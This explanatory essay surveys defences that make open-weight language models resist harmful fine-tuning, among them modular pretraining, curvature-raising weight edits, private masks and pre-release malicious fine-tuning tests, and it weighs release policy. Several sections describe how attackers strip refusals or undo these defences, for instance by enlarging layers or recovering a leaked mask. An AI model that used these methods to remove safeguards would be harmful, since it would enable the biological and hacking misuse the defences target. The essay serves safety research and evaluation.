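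A developer who wants a filtered model for the public and a complete one for trusted laboratories normally has to train two models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, get both from a single training run. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules or GRAM, adds a small module of extra weights to each layer for every restricted subject. If *h* is the input to a layer's main block, the output becomes

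core(*h*) + *m*₁ × module₁(*h*) + *m*₂ × module₂(*h*) + …

where each *m* is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. When the training data is virology, the virology module is on and always learns from it, while the shared weights learn from it only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). On general text, the shared weights always learn and the modules are mostly off. The virology knowledge tends to collect in its own module, which the developer can delete before releasing the weights.

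The researchers tested this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. In models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, deleting a module had about the same effect as filtering its subject from the training data. Producing five versions of the model required one training run instead of five.

GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training data had no labels. An ordinary filter treats an unlabelled virology paper as general text, so the whole model learns from it. GRAM keeps all its modules on for unlabelled text, and the researchers think the module that already specialises in virology absorbs most of what such a paper teaches. After module deletion, the GRAM model was as good at the restricted subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while the filtered model was as good as one 85% of the way through. Both numbers sound high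 because predicting any text depends heavily on general language skill.

GRAM's resistance to fine-tuning is less well tested. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens, and GRAM resisted roughly as well as filtering and much better than an unlearning method. They describe this as a limited adversary's budget and expect that more fine-tuning would partly recover the dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* used about 600 times as much text. GRAM's resistance also appeared to improve with model size, but some improvement was bound to appear because the attack stayed the same size while the models and their training data grew.

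The researchers suggest that developers could delete the sensitive modules before an open-weight release. Nobody could then extract those modules from the public copies, but somebody could still steal the complete model from the developer's computers. They don't yet know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot.

### Whether scarce data is the real barrier

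*Deep Ignorance* concedes that 10,000 steps isn't much, but argues that good training data may be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and the paper suggests that collecting a high-quality fine-tuning dataset could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need a lot of expert help. If the data cost $30,000 and the computing $50, the data would account for nearly the whole cost of the attack.

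That argument works only for knowledge that is hard to find. Maiwald and colleagues left out the cost of collecting protein sequences because most of the relevant ones are already public, so $79 may be close to the full cost for their models. The attack on *Deep Ignorance* was cheap partly because other researchers had already assembled the papers. Genuinely dangerous instructions are probably much harder to assemble than those sequences or papers, but the team say that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset relates to how much a model learns from it.

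Filtering can even make dangerous documents easier to find, because it gathers them in one place. The *Deep Ignorance* team published their models and code but not the documents they removed.

Someone who has the documents may not need to fine-tune, since the filtered models could answer questions about a text in the prompt. The researchers point out that this person could also read the text themselves, so the model may add little. A strong model that can work through hundreds of papers would add more, and its developer can't rely on filtering to limit what it does with them.

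Scarce data doesn't protect against harms that require no special knowledge, such as those from the 4chan fine-tune. The *Deep Ignorance* team also tested models that another group had pretrained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful content. These models didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. The team suspects that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests.

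Maiwald and colleagues propose controlling access to the dangerous data. Their results give this some support, because removing some groups of viruses mostly hurt predictions for those groups, which suggests that a model can't easily fill in a missing group from the others. But in Wei and colleagues' experiments with Evo 2, fine-tuning on related viruses quickly improved the model's predictions for a virus they had held back, while predictions for more distant groups improved only partly or not at all. Access controls would therefore also have to cover the relatives of a dangerous virus, including many that biologists study for ordinary medical reasons.

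## Slowing all fine-tuning by altering the weights

Rosati and colleagues developed SpecDef, which changes some of a finished model's weights within seconds. The model's answers stay the same, but further training on any data becomes extremely difficult. Unlike data filtering, SpecDef can be applied after pretraining, and unlike defences such as TAR, it doesn't need examples of the harmful task.

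### Distance, bad minima and curvature

Rosati and colleagues treat resistance as a matter of how many steps a fine-tune needs. That number depends on whether training gets stuck in a bad local minimum, how far the weights have to move, and how sharply the loss curves.

They reject trapping fine-tuning in bad local minima because these are rare, hard to find and possible to escape. They also reject moving the weights far from solutions, because pretrained weights are already close to most of them. They consider hiding the slope of the loss behind random noise, but researchers defeated this method in 2018 when it was used to defend against misleading inputs. They also consider flattening the loss, but an attacker could then take larger steps.

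That leaves curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. If *L* is the largest curvature in any direction, gradient descent is stable only at learning rates below 2/*L*. For ordinary gradient descent, the number of steps that guarantees a slope no larger than *ε* is

(*L* × distance)² / *ε*²

Nesterov's method has the best guarantee of any method that uses only slopes. On a bowl-shaped loss, it gets within *ε* of the lowest loss in

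√(2*L* × distance² / *ε*) − 1

steps. Raising the curvature 10,000-fold multiplies the first number by 100 million and the second by about 100.

These formulas give a number of steps that is guaranteed to be enough, but as Nguyen and colleagues point out, an attacker may need far fewer. The limit on the learning rate is a stronger argument for SpecDef, because fine-tuning at a higher rate can break the model.

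### Adding a second weight

In the example with one weight, fine-tuning took five steps to bring *w* within 1/32 of its target. Suppose the model has a second weight, *v*, and the loss is

½(*w* − 1)² + ½ × 10*v*²

The best value of *v* is 0, and *v* is already almost there, so the fine-tune only needs to change *w*. But both weights share a learning rate. At a rate of 0.5, each step multiplies *v* by 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4, so an error of 0.001 in *v* grows to about 1 after five steps and to more than 1,000 after ten. To prevent this, the attacker has to keep the learning rate below 0.2. At 0.1, the error in *w* shrinks by only a tenth per step.

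| Curvature in the *v* direction | Learning rate must stay below | Rate used | Steps until the error in *w* is 1/32 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second weight | 2 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 33 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 345 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | about 34,700 |

Starting ten times as far from the loss minimum added only three or four steps to the attacker's fine-tuning, but making the loss ten times as curved multiplies the number of steps by about ten.

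An attacker can recover some of this with well-chosen momentum, and even the last row would then take only a few hundred steps. Rosati and colleagues therefore aim for curvature so high that the only stable learning rates are too small to have any effect. Very small updates can have no effect because computers store weights with limited precision, so a weight stored as 1.00 is still 1.00 after a change of 0.0001.

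### How SpecDef raises the curvature

Suppose part of a model multiplies its input by *p* and then by *q*, and both are 1. If a developer changes *p* to 100 and *q* to 0.01, the output stays the same. But a small change in *q* now affects the output 100 times as much, and with a squared-error loss, the curvature in the *q* direction is 10,000 times as high. An attacker has to lower the learning rate to keep *q* stable, which makes all the other weights learn slowly, as *w* did.

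*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) tested this rescaling on a small matrix problem. Plain gradient descent diverged at the two higher learning rates and almost stalled at the lowest. Adam reached the solution at all three rates, but more slowly. So rescaling by 100 isn't enough to stop the kind of optimizer most people use.

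SpecDef does the same with whole weight matrices. A matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are called its singular values. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values by a chosen number, such as 10,000, and adds a layer that cancels the change. In most of their language-model tests, Rosati and colleagues altered the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. Altering ten layers of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which has about 20 billion weights, took less than 15 seconds.

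They prove that the largest curvature is at least

*a* × *s* × *c* × cos *θ*₁ × cos *θ*₂

where *s* is the largest singular value of one weight matrix, *a* and *c* are singular values of terms that depend on the data and the rest of the network, and the angles measure how well the directions of these terms line up. If the directions are at right angles, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing, which is one reason to alter several layers. In a small three-layer network, raising *s* from 1 to 1,000 increased the average curvature of the network's output from about 1.5 to 580. The bound averaged 309.

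The altered models kept their abilities. Even with a multiplier of one billion, scores on four general benchmarks changed by no more than a point.

### Results on language models

The researchers stopped each attack when the model passed 60% on the harmful measure or when its perplexity, which reflects how badly it predicts ordinary text, doubled. They call this doubling divergence and count it as a successful defence because it leaves the attacker with a broken model. The table shows results at the lowest learning rate in each experiment, averaged over the runs. The biology tests on Llama-3.1-8B used a version that had already been through unlearning.

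| Attack | No SpecDef | Multiplier 1,000 | Multiplier 10,000 | Multiplier 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, Llama-3.1-8B | 62% after 120 steps | 42% after 176 steps, some runs broke | 20%, every run broke | 22%, every run broke |
| Harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B | 62% after 293 steps | 67% after 33 steps, some runs broke | 62% after 13 steps, some runs broke | 4%, every run broke |
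| Harmful requests, GPT-OSS-20B with LoRA | 61% after 580 steps | 67% after 16 steps, some runs broke | 26%, every run broke | Not reported |

With a large enough multiplier, SpecDef stopped every attack in these tests, which none of the earlier defences did. But the attacked models broke, usually within 10 to 20 steps, so the experiments don't show a working model that learns slowly. They also don't show whether a much longer attack at a lower learning rate would succeed. The researchers didn't test rates too low for the undefended model to reach the target within 510 steps, but an attacker could train for longer.

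A multiplier that is too small can help the attacker. Higher curvature makes slopes steeper, so a fine-tune that stays stable learns faster. In the clearest case, a model already protected with RepNoise gave harmful answers to only 10% of test questions after 2,597 steps of fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate. After the researchers added SpecDef with a multiplier of 1,000, the share of harmful answers passed 60% in about 40 steps, and none of the runs broke. A developer would therefore have to test the multiplier on each model, and a mistake could remove protection the model already had.

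Some of the figures for harmful requests are also hard to interpret, because the classifier that graded the answers sometimes marks repetitive or garbled text as harmful.

Optimizers that take curvature into account did not defeat SpecDef when its multiplier was high. Even Muon, the most successful of the three tested, broke the model in every run once the multiplier reached 100,000.

### Results on Stable Diffusion

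The researchers also tested SpecDef on the nudity and Van Gogh tests they had used for IMMA. With a multiplier of 10,000 on all 48 matrices that connect the prompt to the image, the attacked model produced no pictures with nudity, whereas IMMA had left 62 out of 205. But a model that no longer produced recognisable pictures would also get a perfect score.

That did happen in the Van Gogh test, where the strongest settings produced only black images. With a multiplier of 1,000 on the same matrices, the images did not all turn black, and they were 2% to 30% less similar to the originals than an unprotected model's, depending on the similarity measure.

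### What an informed attacker can undo

Rosati and colleagues assume that a network's inputs are limited in size and that the parts between its weight matrices, such as activation functions, don't greatly amplify changes. Under these assumptions, they prove that a defender can raise curvature without limit only through the weight matrices. They also prove that an attacker can reduce the largest singular value from *M* to *M*^(1/*k*) by making the network about *k* times as large. The compute the attacker needs therefore grows in proportion to the size of the enlarged model, while the defender's multiplier shrinks very quickly.

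They tested this on a single altered layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Defender's multiplier | Left at 2 times the size | Left at 3 times | Left at 4 times | Smallest size at which the attack worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 316 | 46 | 18 | 2 times |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 100 | 32 | 3 times |
| 1 billion | 31,623 | 1,000 | 178 | 4 times |

The attack failed when the remaining multiplier was 1,000 or more and worked when it was 316 or less. Raising the original multiplier 10,000-fold, from 100,000 to one billion, meant the attacker had to double the layer's size only one more time.

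Undoing SpecDef takes more memory and time when it covers the whole model. The researchers altered all the layers of SmolLM2, a model with 360 million weights, using a multiplier of 10 million. By their count, the attacker then needed about ten times as many weights. Memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes, which still fits on a good gaming graphics card, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. A tenfold increase in weights would be a much bigger obstacle for someone attacking a model with hundreds of billions of them.

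An attacker may be able to avoid even this slowdown. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about SpecDef can reverse it directly, because they did not try to hide the changes. Sakamoto and colleagues say that reversing such simple rescalings takes almost no effort. The slowdown in the theorem therefore matters mainly for a better-hidden version, which nobody has yet demonstrated.

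A defender could try to hide the changes by training the model towards high curvature instead of rescaling it by a known rule. Sakamoto and colleagues tried this on a small image classifier, with 29 penalty strengths and three learning rates. None of the runs reached high curvature while keeping the classifier's outputs the same, even though rescaling produces such weights easily. They call the approach self-defeating because the defender has to use gradient descent to find weights on which gradient descent fails.

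Rosati and colleagues conclude that controlling the speed of learning can't make open weights secure. Their proof covers only defences that raise curvature, but they also argue against defences based on bad minima or distance, using other researchers' theory and experiments. Data filtering is a different kind of defence from controlling the speed of learning.

### Every fine-tune, good or bad

SpecDef doesn't distinguish between harmful and harmless training data. The paper lists as a limitation that the method "prevents training on all distributions". A hospital that tried to teach a SpecDef model the 800 phenotype codes would face the same limit on its learning rate as an attacker, and would probably end up with a broken model after a few steps. So SpecDef doesn't solve the problem of blocking specific fine-tunes.

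This also makes SpecDef less valuable when nobody is trying to defeat it, which is when Rosati and colleagues think it is most useful. With SpecDef, refusals survive ordinary fine-tuning only because the fine-tuning fails, so it would suit only a developer who wants people to run a model but never adapt it.

The hospital would also have a good reason to undo SpecDef. The developer could instead give the hospital the original weights, but the block would then depend on who is asking for them.

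### Private-mask pretraining

In *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) build that choice into pretraining. The developer gives everyone the same weights, but also gives trusted users a secret that makes the model easier to fine-tune.

The secret is a mask, a list that marks each weight as trained or frozen. To choose it, the developer runs a 500-step warm-up and, once the set of 70% of weights with the largest slopes has stopped changing, marks those weights as trained. Pretraining then updates only those weights. The other 30% keep their random starting values but still take part in every calculation, so the trained weights adapt to them. The developer then publishes all the weights but not the mask.

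An authorised user fine-tunes only the trained weights. Anyone else has to update all the model's weights, which disturbs the random values that the trained weights rely on. Wang and colleagues found that a model's loss rose sharply when they shifted all its weights slightly in a random direction, but stayed low when they shifted only the trained weights.

Their theoretical argument is weaker than this measurement. They argue that a small fine-tuning step without the mask makes the model worse at its pretraining task on average, because the loss curves upward in the frozen directions. But nobody has optimised the frozen weights, so the loss usually has a slope there too. For small steps the slope matters more than the curvature, so changing those weights could improve the model. Even if the model did get worse at its pretraining task, it could still learn a new task well.

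Wang and colleagues pretrained GPT-2 and a 1.1-billion-weight model based on the TinyLlama design, then fine-tuned them on GLUE, a collection of short language tests. The table shows the larger model's accuracy with full fine-tuning and no access to the mask. The averages cover all nine test sets.

| Test | Ordinary, before | Ordinary, after | Private mask, before | Private mask, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
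| Positive or negative film reviews | 50.7% | 83.1% | 50.8% | 76.0% |
| Whether two questions mean the same | 36.8% | 86.5% | 38.7% | 78.2% |
| Whether a text answers a question | 50.6% | 79.4% | 50.7% | 63.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 68.6% | 42.2% | 59.6% |

Fine-tuning improved the ordinary model by about 30 points and the private-mask model by about 17. The reduction was consistent, and changing the learning rate or training for longer didn't remove it. But an unauthorised user still got more than half the benefit, so "non-fine-tunable" overstates the result.

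Wang and colleagues also report that the method preserves the model's original abilities. Sakamoto and colleagues object that the scores before fine-tuning are close to guessing with or without the mask, so there was little ability to lose. The scores are this low because the pretraining settings amount to only about 164 million tokens, less than a three-thousandth of what each *Deep Ignorance* model received. A fully trained model might lose much more if 30% of its weights were stuck at random values.

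On every test, authorised users with the mask did at least as well as unauthorised users, but Wang and colleagues say the mask only partly makes up for the damage. The hospital would have to apply for access and might still get a worse result than from an ordinary open model.

### If the mask leaks

Anyone who obtains the mask can fine-tune the model as an authorised user does, for any purpose. Wang and colleagues didn't test a leak, but their results for authorised users show what an attacker would gain. The developer can't change the mask after release, because it is fixed by the released weights, and everyone with access has the same one. For a model with 1.1 billion weights, the mask is easy to copy, at about 140 megabytes. An authorised user could also reveal it by accident if they published their fine-tuned model, because comparing it with the original release would show which weights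 had been trained.

An attacker might also work out the mask without a leak. Wang and colleagues compared the slopes of trained and frozen weights on new text and found the two groups overlap too much to separate reliably. But they assumed the attacker doesn't know what share of the weights the mask covers or what the slopes normally look like, and anyone who has read the paper can make a good guess at the share. Their chart also leaves out slopes close to zero, which belong mostly to frozen weights and could be the most useful clue. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that the sizes of the weights or the curvature of the loss might reveal the mask too. Nobody has reported trying, so it isn't clear how hard the mask would be to find.

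### Making each training step expensive

Sakamoto and colleagues propose another way to hinder all fine-tuning, called DLR-Lock. A model answering questions can discard each layer's result once the next layer has used it, but training has to store or recalculate those results to work out how to adjust the weights. DLR-Lock replaces one block in every layer with a chain of about 140 thin layers that does nearly the same calculation with about the same number of weights. Because the chain is longer, training needs far more memory, and standard fine-tuning settings work less well on it.

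They fine-tuned locked and ordinary versions of Qwen3 on Wikipedia text. At 1.7 billion weights, the ordinary model matched the locked model's best result with a tenth as much text. Including the extra calculation, the locked model needed at least 13 times as much computing. It also took 189 times as long to run, but some of that time was due to slow software that an attacker could partly improve.

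The lock reduced the quality of larger models. On MMLU, the version with 1.7 billion weights fell from 55% to 49%, and the version with 8 billion from 73% to 58%. Sakamoto and colleagues expect a longer conversion to close much of that gap.

An attacker can also convert the model back. This takes roughly as much computation as locking it, which for the smallest Qwen3 model was about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. A modern data-centre chip could do that in under two hours at its theoretical top speed, though it would take considerably longer in practice. One person could convert the model and share the result. Sakamoto and colleagues note that the conversion works best with text similar to the original pretraining data, which outsiders may not have.

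### Slowing only the harmful fine-tune

Rosati and colleagues suggest that later methods could limit the slowdown to particular kinds of data. Nguyen and colleagues attempt this with BECON, which reshapes the loss only on harmful examples. It makes that loss nearly flat around the released weights, so that each training step achieves little, and it widens the gap between the loss's largest and smallest curvature.

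They tested the two parts separately on a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, as a hosted service might use it, with harmful examples making up a fifth of the customer's data. After fine-tuning, a model with ordinary safety training gave harmful answers to 24% of test requests. Changing the curvature alone lowered this to 20%, flattening alone lowered it to 10%, and the two together lowered it to 4%. At the modest levels of curvature that training can reach, flattening seems to account for most of the reduction.

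Harmless fine-tuning still mostly worked. The protected model scored 93.5% on film reviews, compared with 93.9% for an unprotected one, and did better at sorting news articles. It did slightly worse at school mathematics, scoring 16% instead of 18%. Even before any fine-tuning, its scores on some tests of general ability fell by up to five points.

Against an attacker who had the weights and trained only on harmful data, BECON worked well at first. After five passes through the data, the model gave harmful answers to 1% of requests, compared with 13% for RepNoise and 43% for TAR. BECON's rate rose to 27% after 20 passes and 50% after 50. Nguyen and colleagues say that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it.

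A higher learning rate had a similar effect. The model gave harmful answers to 34% of requests at ten times the lowest rate tested, and to 55% at a hundred times. This fits Rosati and colleagues' warning that a flatter loss lets an attacker take larger steps.

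## Testing the worst case before release: gpt-oss and Inkling

None of the safeguards described so far reliably stops a determined attacker who has the weights. A developer can therefore test how much harm the model could do without safeguards. The developer fine-tunes the model for harm in-house, measures what it can then do, and publishes the weights only if the result is tolerable. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests and calls the method malicious fine-tuning.

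In the notation used earlier, best(*θ*) is the highest harmful score an attacker can reach from the released weights. An in-house attack gives only a lower bound on it. If the fine-tuned model is dangerous, the developer knows that releasing the weights is dangerous, but if it is weak, a better attack may still exist. A developer who hopes to release the model has little incentive to look for one, so the test's reliability depends heavily on how strong the simulated attacker is and who checks the work.

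### OpenAI's simulated attacker

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good training software, specialised data and at least a million dollars for computing, but lacked the means to train an equally good model from scratch. Most tests of defences simulate a far weaker attacker.

The researchers trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, with the reinforcement-learning software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. Rewarding the model for complying with harmful requests brought refusals close to zero without lowering its scores on general benchmarks. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking.

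OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, also tracks whether models can speed up AI research. The team left this area out because they thought gpt-oss was far from dangerous in it and that a little more fine-tuning wouldn't change that. In biology, a model reaches the framework's main threshold, High, if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

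### Biology

For biology, the team trained the model on specialist questions and laboratory procedures, with a web browser available. They compared it with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that doesn't refuse requests, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
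|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: finding errors in laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about the stages of creating a threat | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench: procedures that aren't online | Lower | Clearly higher |

On the long-answer test, the released model scored zero because it refused every question. After fine-tuning, it beat the expert baseline of about 20%. A developer who tested only the released weights would have missed this ability. On ProtocolQA, the fine-tuned model still scored below the expert baseline of 54%, although the team had built training data for the skill it tests.

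SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests, in which the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. The main finding, that gpt-oss stayed below o3, therefore comes from OpenAI's own tests.

The comparison with open-weight models probably overstates the added risk, because the team didn't fine-tune the other models. The same fine-tuning might well have raised Kimi K2's scores too.

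### Hacking

The hacking version trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a small system to find hidden text. On a separate set of professional-level challenges, it did slightly better than before this training, but the difference was within the margin of error, and o3 scored higher. The team also tested the models on five simulated networks, where an attacker must chain several steps together, and every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints.

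Fine-tuning did little to improve gpt-oss's performance on the hacking tasks. The original model never refused them, so removing refusals didn't help. The browser hardly helped either, because the model didn't try it 74% of the time and found something useful only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as misjudging time limits or abandoning a promising approach too early.

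An attacker can also keep trying. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. If attempts were independent, a model with a one-in-ten chance of solving a challenge would need only 14 attempts to have a 75% chance of solving it, but a model that fails a challenge once tends to fail it again. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws might be able to make hundreds of attempts, while one attacking a live system would risk being noticed.

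### How close to High?

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the worst-case gpt-oss was weaker than o3, which was below High, and that it added little to what existing open-weight models could do. OpenAI released the weights partly because of these results.

The first half of that argument depends on o3 being well below the High threshold, and in biology it may not have been. The independent evaluator METR (2025), which reviewed the methods before the release, describes o3 as close to the threshold. o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests at the time. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests finding errors in procedures, so the case for placing o3 below High relied heavily on that one test. OpenAI was already treating another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

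METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process", and later said that it has internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, which it set in advance but did not share. Without those thresholds, nobody outside the company can tell how close the fine-tuned model came to High.

METR was fairly satisfied with the methods. It made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine, and METR considers five of its six most urgent ones implemented. But OpenAI had limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published review. METR says this did not change its conclusions, though OpenAI had it remove a reference to an earlier draft of the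 paper.

The tests did not cover some ways of producing a dangerous model. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss and publishes the result for others to build on. Wallace and colleagues themselves note that training a model in harmless skills can also give it dangerous ones.

They also concede that their datasets were small and patchy, with plenty of cryptography but no previously unknown flaws in real software, and that they gave the model only simple tools. Other researchers have got better results with more elaborate ones.

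They also did no further pretraining, which may be the most important gap. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data and cut several other biology datasets by about half. gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose data had not been halved, so the team suggested that attackers might not gain much from adding biology text back. But halving a dataset probably leaves most of its facts in the remaining half or elsewhere, so the comparison doesn't show what an attacker would gain by restoring the material OpenAI removed entirely. The researchers acknowledge that restoring it could raise the scores.

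### Inkling

Thinking Machines also tested for the worst case before releasing Inkling in July 2026. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (Thinking Machines, 2026) reports that the company tested Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small itself, gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling, and ran a fine-tuning study to find the worst-case capabilities.

Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users on topics such as suicide and eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and hacking abilities. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

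Thinking Machines Lab gave much less detail about its fine-tuning study of Inkling than OpenAI gave about its study of gpt-oss. In the model card, the company mentions "refusal-suppressed variants" meant to show what the model can do without its safeguards, but gives no scores for them. The safety scores it published are for the released model. Inkling scored 98.6% on StrongREJECT, for example, about the same as every other model in the comparison, but a short fine-tune can wipe out that kind of score.

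The description also covers only the first half of OpenAI's procedure. Removing refusals shows what a model already knows. OpenAI then trained for biology and hacking, and in biology the extra training accounted for part of the gain. Omitting this step matters more for Inkling than for most models. The software developer Simon Willison noted that Thinking Machines presents it as "a good open-weights base for customization" rather than as the strongest model available. If a company expects people to fine-tune its model, outsiders need to know what the model can do after a fine-tune aimed at harm.

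Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It says that scoring below the most dangerous models isn't enough, and that it also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. Wallace and colleagues admit that their own comparison left out ease of fine-tuning.

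### A baseline that rises with every release

Both developers relied at least partly on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with other models. There are two possible rules for a release:

absolute rule: best(new model) ≤ limit

marginal rule: best(new model) − best(strongest open model so far) ≤ allowed increase

Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 40 on some harmful task, a score of 60 would be dangerous, and developers accept an increase of up to 3 points per release. If seven releases in a row each add 3 points, the seventh scores 61 without any developer breaking the marginal rule. Developers also couldn't enforce a 3-point rule reliably, since some of OpenAI's tests had margins of error several points wide.

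The marginal rule makes sense for each developer separately, because attackers can switch to an equally capable open model. But each release also raises the baseline for the next developer, and the rule doesn't account for that downside. The least careful developer sets the baseline, because releasing one dangerous model without testing it makes every later model of similar strength look acceptable.

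This has started to matter for hacking. In August 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could get through a simulated network without hints. By September 2026, the open-weight model that Anthropic tested could sometimes build a complete browser exploit. A developer could now release an equally skilled model under the marginal rule.

General ability is also rising fast. Thinking Machines announced Inkling 2 Small about three months after Inkling-Small. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) scores the newer model at 31 on an index of general ability, 18 points above Inkling-Small. Some of that gain comes from the newer model writing about four times as much text per task.

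Wallace and colleagues anticipated this problem and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, because a series of releases could otherwise become dangerous even if each one added only a little risk. One partial fix would be to keep comparing new models with a fixed set of old ones to track the total increase in risk. Developers would still need to set a limit on that increase, preferably a public one.

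### New attacks on old weights

The results of a malicious fine-tuning test can also become outdated. OpenAI tested gpt-oss with the methods it had in the summer of 2025, but attackers can apply later methods to the same weights for as long as copies exist. Training data may get easier to produce as well. OpenAI used o3 to plant errors in laboratory procedures, then trained gpt-oss to find them. An attacker can now produce that kind of data with open-weight models much stronger than gpt-oss.

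However, an attacker with better fine-tuning methods will normally use them on a stronger open-weight model than gpt-oss if one is available. Old weights become a serious worry if developers later become more careful or better at filtering, so that an early release remains the best starting point for some harmful task. A developer can allow for this by requiring a wide margin below the limit. OpenAI doesn't seem to have had such a margin in biology, where the fine-tuned model roughly matched o3 on the outside tests and o3 was close to High.

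### Defensive uses and staged access

The main reply is that open weights also help defenders. Thinking Machines points out that the winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. It also argues that researchers needed to study open weights directly to learn how shallow refusals are. OpenAI turned gpt-oss into gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models it recommends for checking content against a policy the user supplies.

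These benefits are real, though not all of them depend on publishing the weights. OpenAI could have built gpt-oss-safeguard from private weights, but openness lets other people run and change it on their own machines. Thinking Machines also accepts that the overall effect on security is uncertain, because attackers could use the same skills against the many unpatched systems.

Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages. A company can first offer the model through an online service, then let customers fine-tune it there, and publish the weights last. This gives selected defenders a head start, and the company keeps control until the final stage. Thinking Machines says a model needn't reach that stage, but it hasn't yet said what evidence would justify moving a model to the next stage or holding it back.

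Inkling 2 Small was the first test of this approach. According to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), customers could use and fine-tune the model on the company's service from 5 November, and the weights were to follow the next week, once outside safety tests were complete. A week gives defenders very little time. The company announced the release before those tests had finished, which suggests that it didn't expect them to change its plans, even if it would have held the weights back after a bad result. By 1 December, Amazon was listing Inkling 2 Small among open-weight models.

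### Ergo, Mistral Large 4 and Kimi K3.1

Amazon released its own open-weight model, Ergo, that day. Amazon (2026) compares Ergo with 12 other models, including Mistral Large 4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, on coding, science, machine learning and office work. None of these benchmarks measures what a model can do after someone fine-tunes it for harm. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether Amazon, Mistral or the developer of Kimi ran malicious fine-tuning tests, and outsiders can't use it to estimate the worst case for any of the three models.

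It does suggest that OpenAI's reasoning from 2025 would be hard to repeat. On a set of software tasks that Amazon kept out of training, Ergo solved 65%, compared with 55% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 41% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, both closed models of the previous generation. OpenAI could reassure people about gpt-oss by pointing to a stronger closed model that was still below High. The developer of a leading open-weight model would now have trouble finding such a model, at least in biology, where OpenAI had a product at the High level by July 2025. Ergo's software results don't prove that it is good at biology, but somebody would have to test that.

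Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued. They wrote that developers would then probably need new approaches to keep releasing weights safely, and their first example was a way to stop users from fine-tuning a model towards certain tasks.
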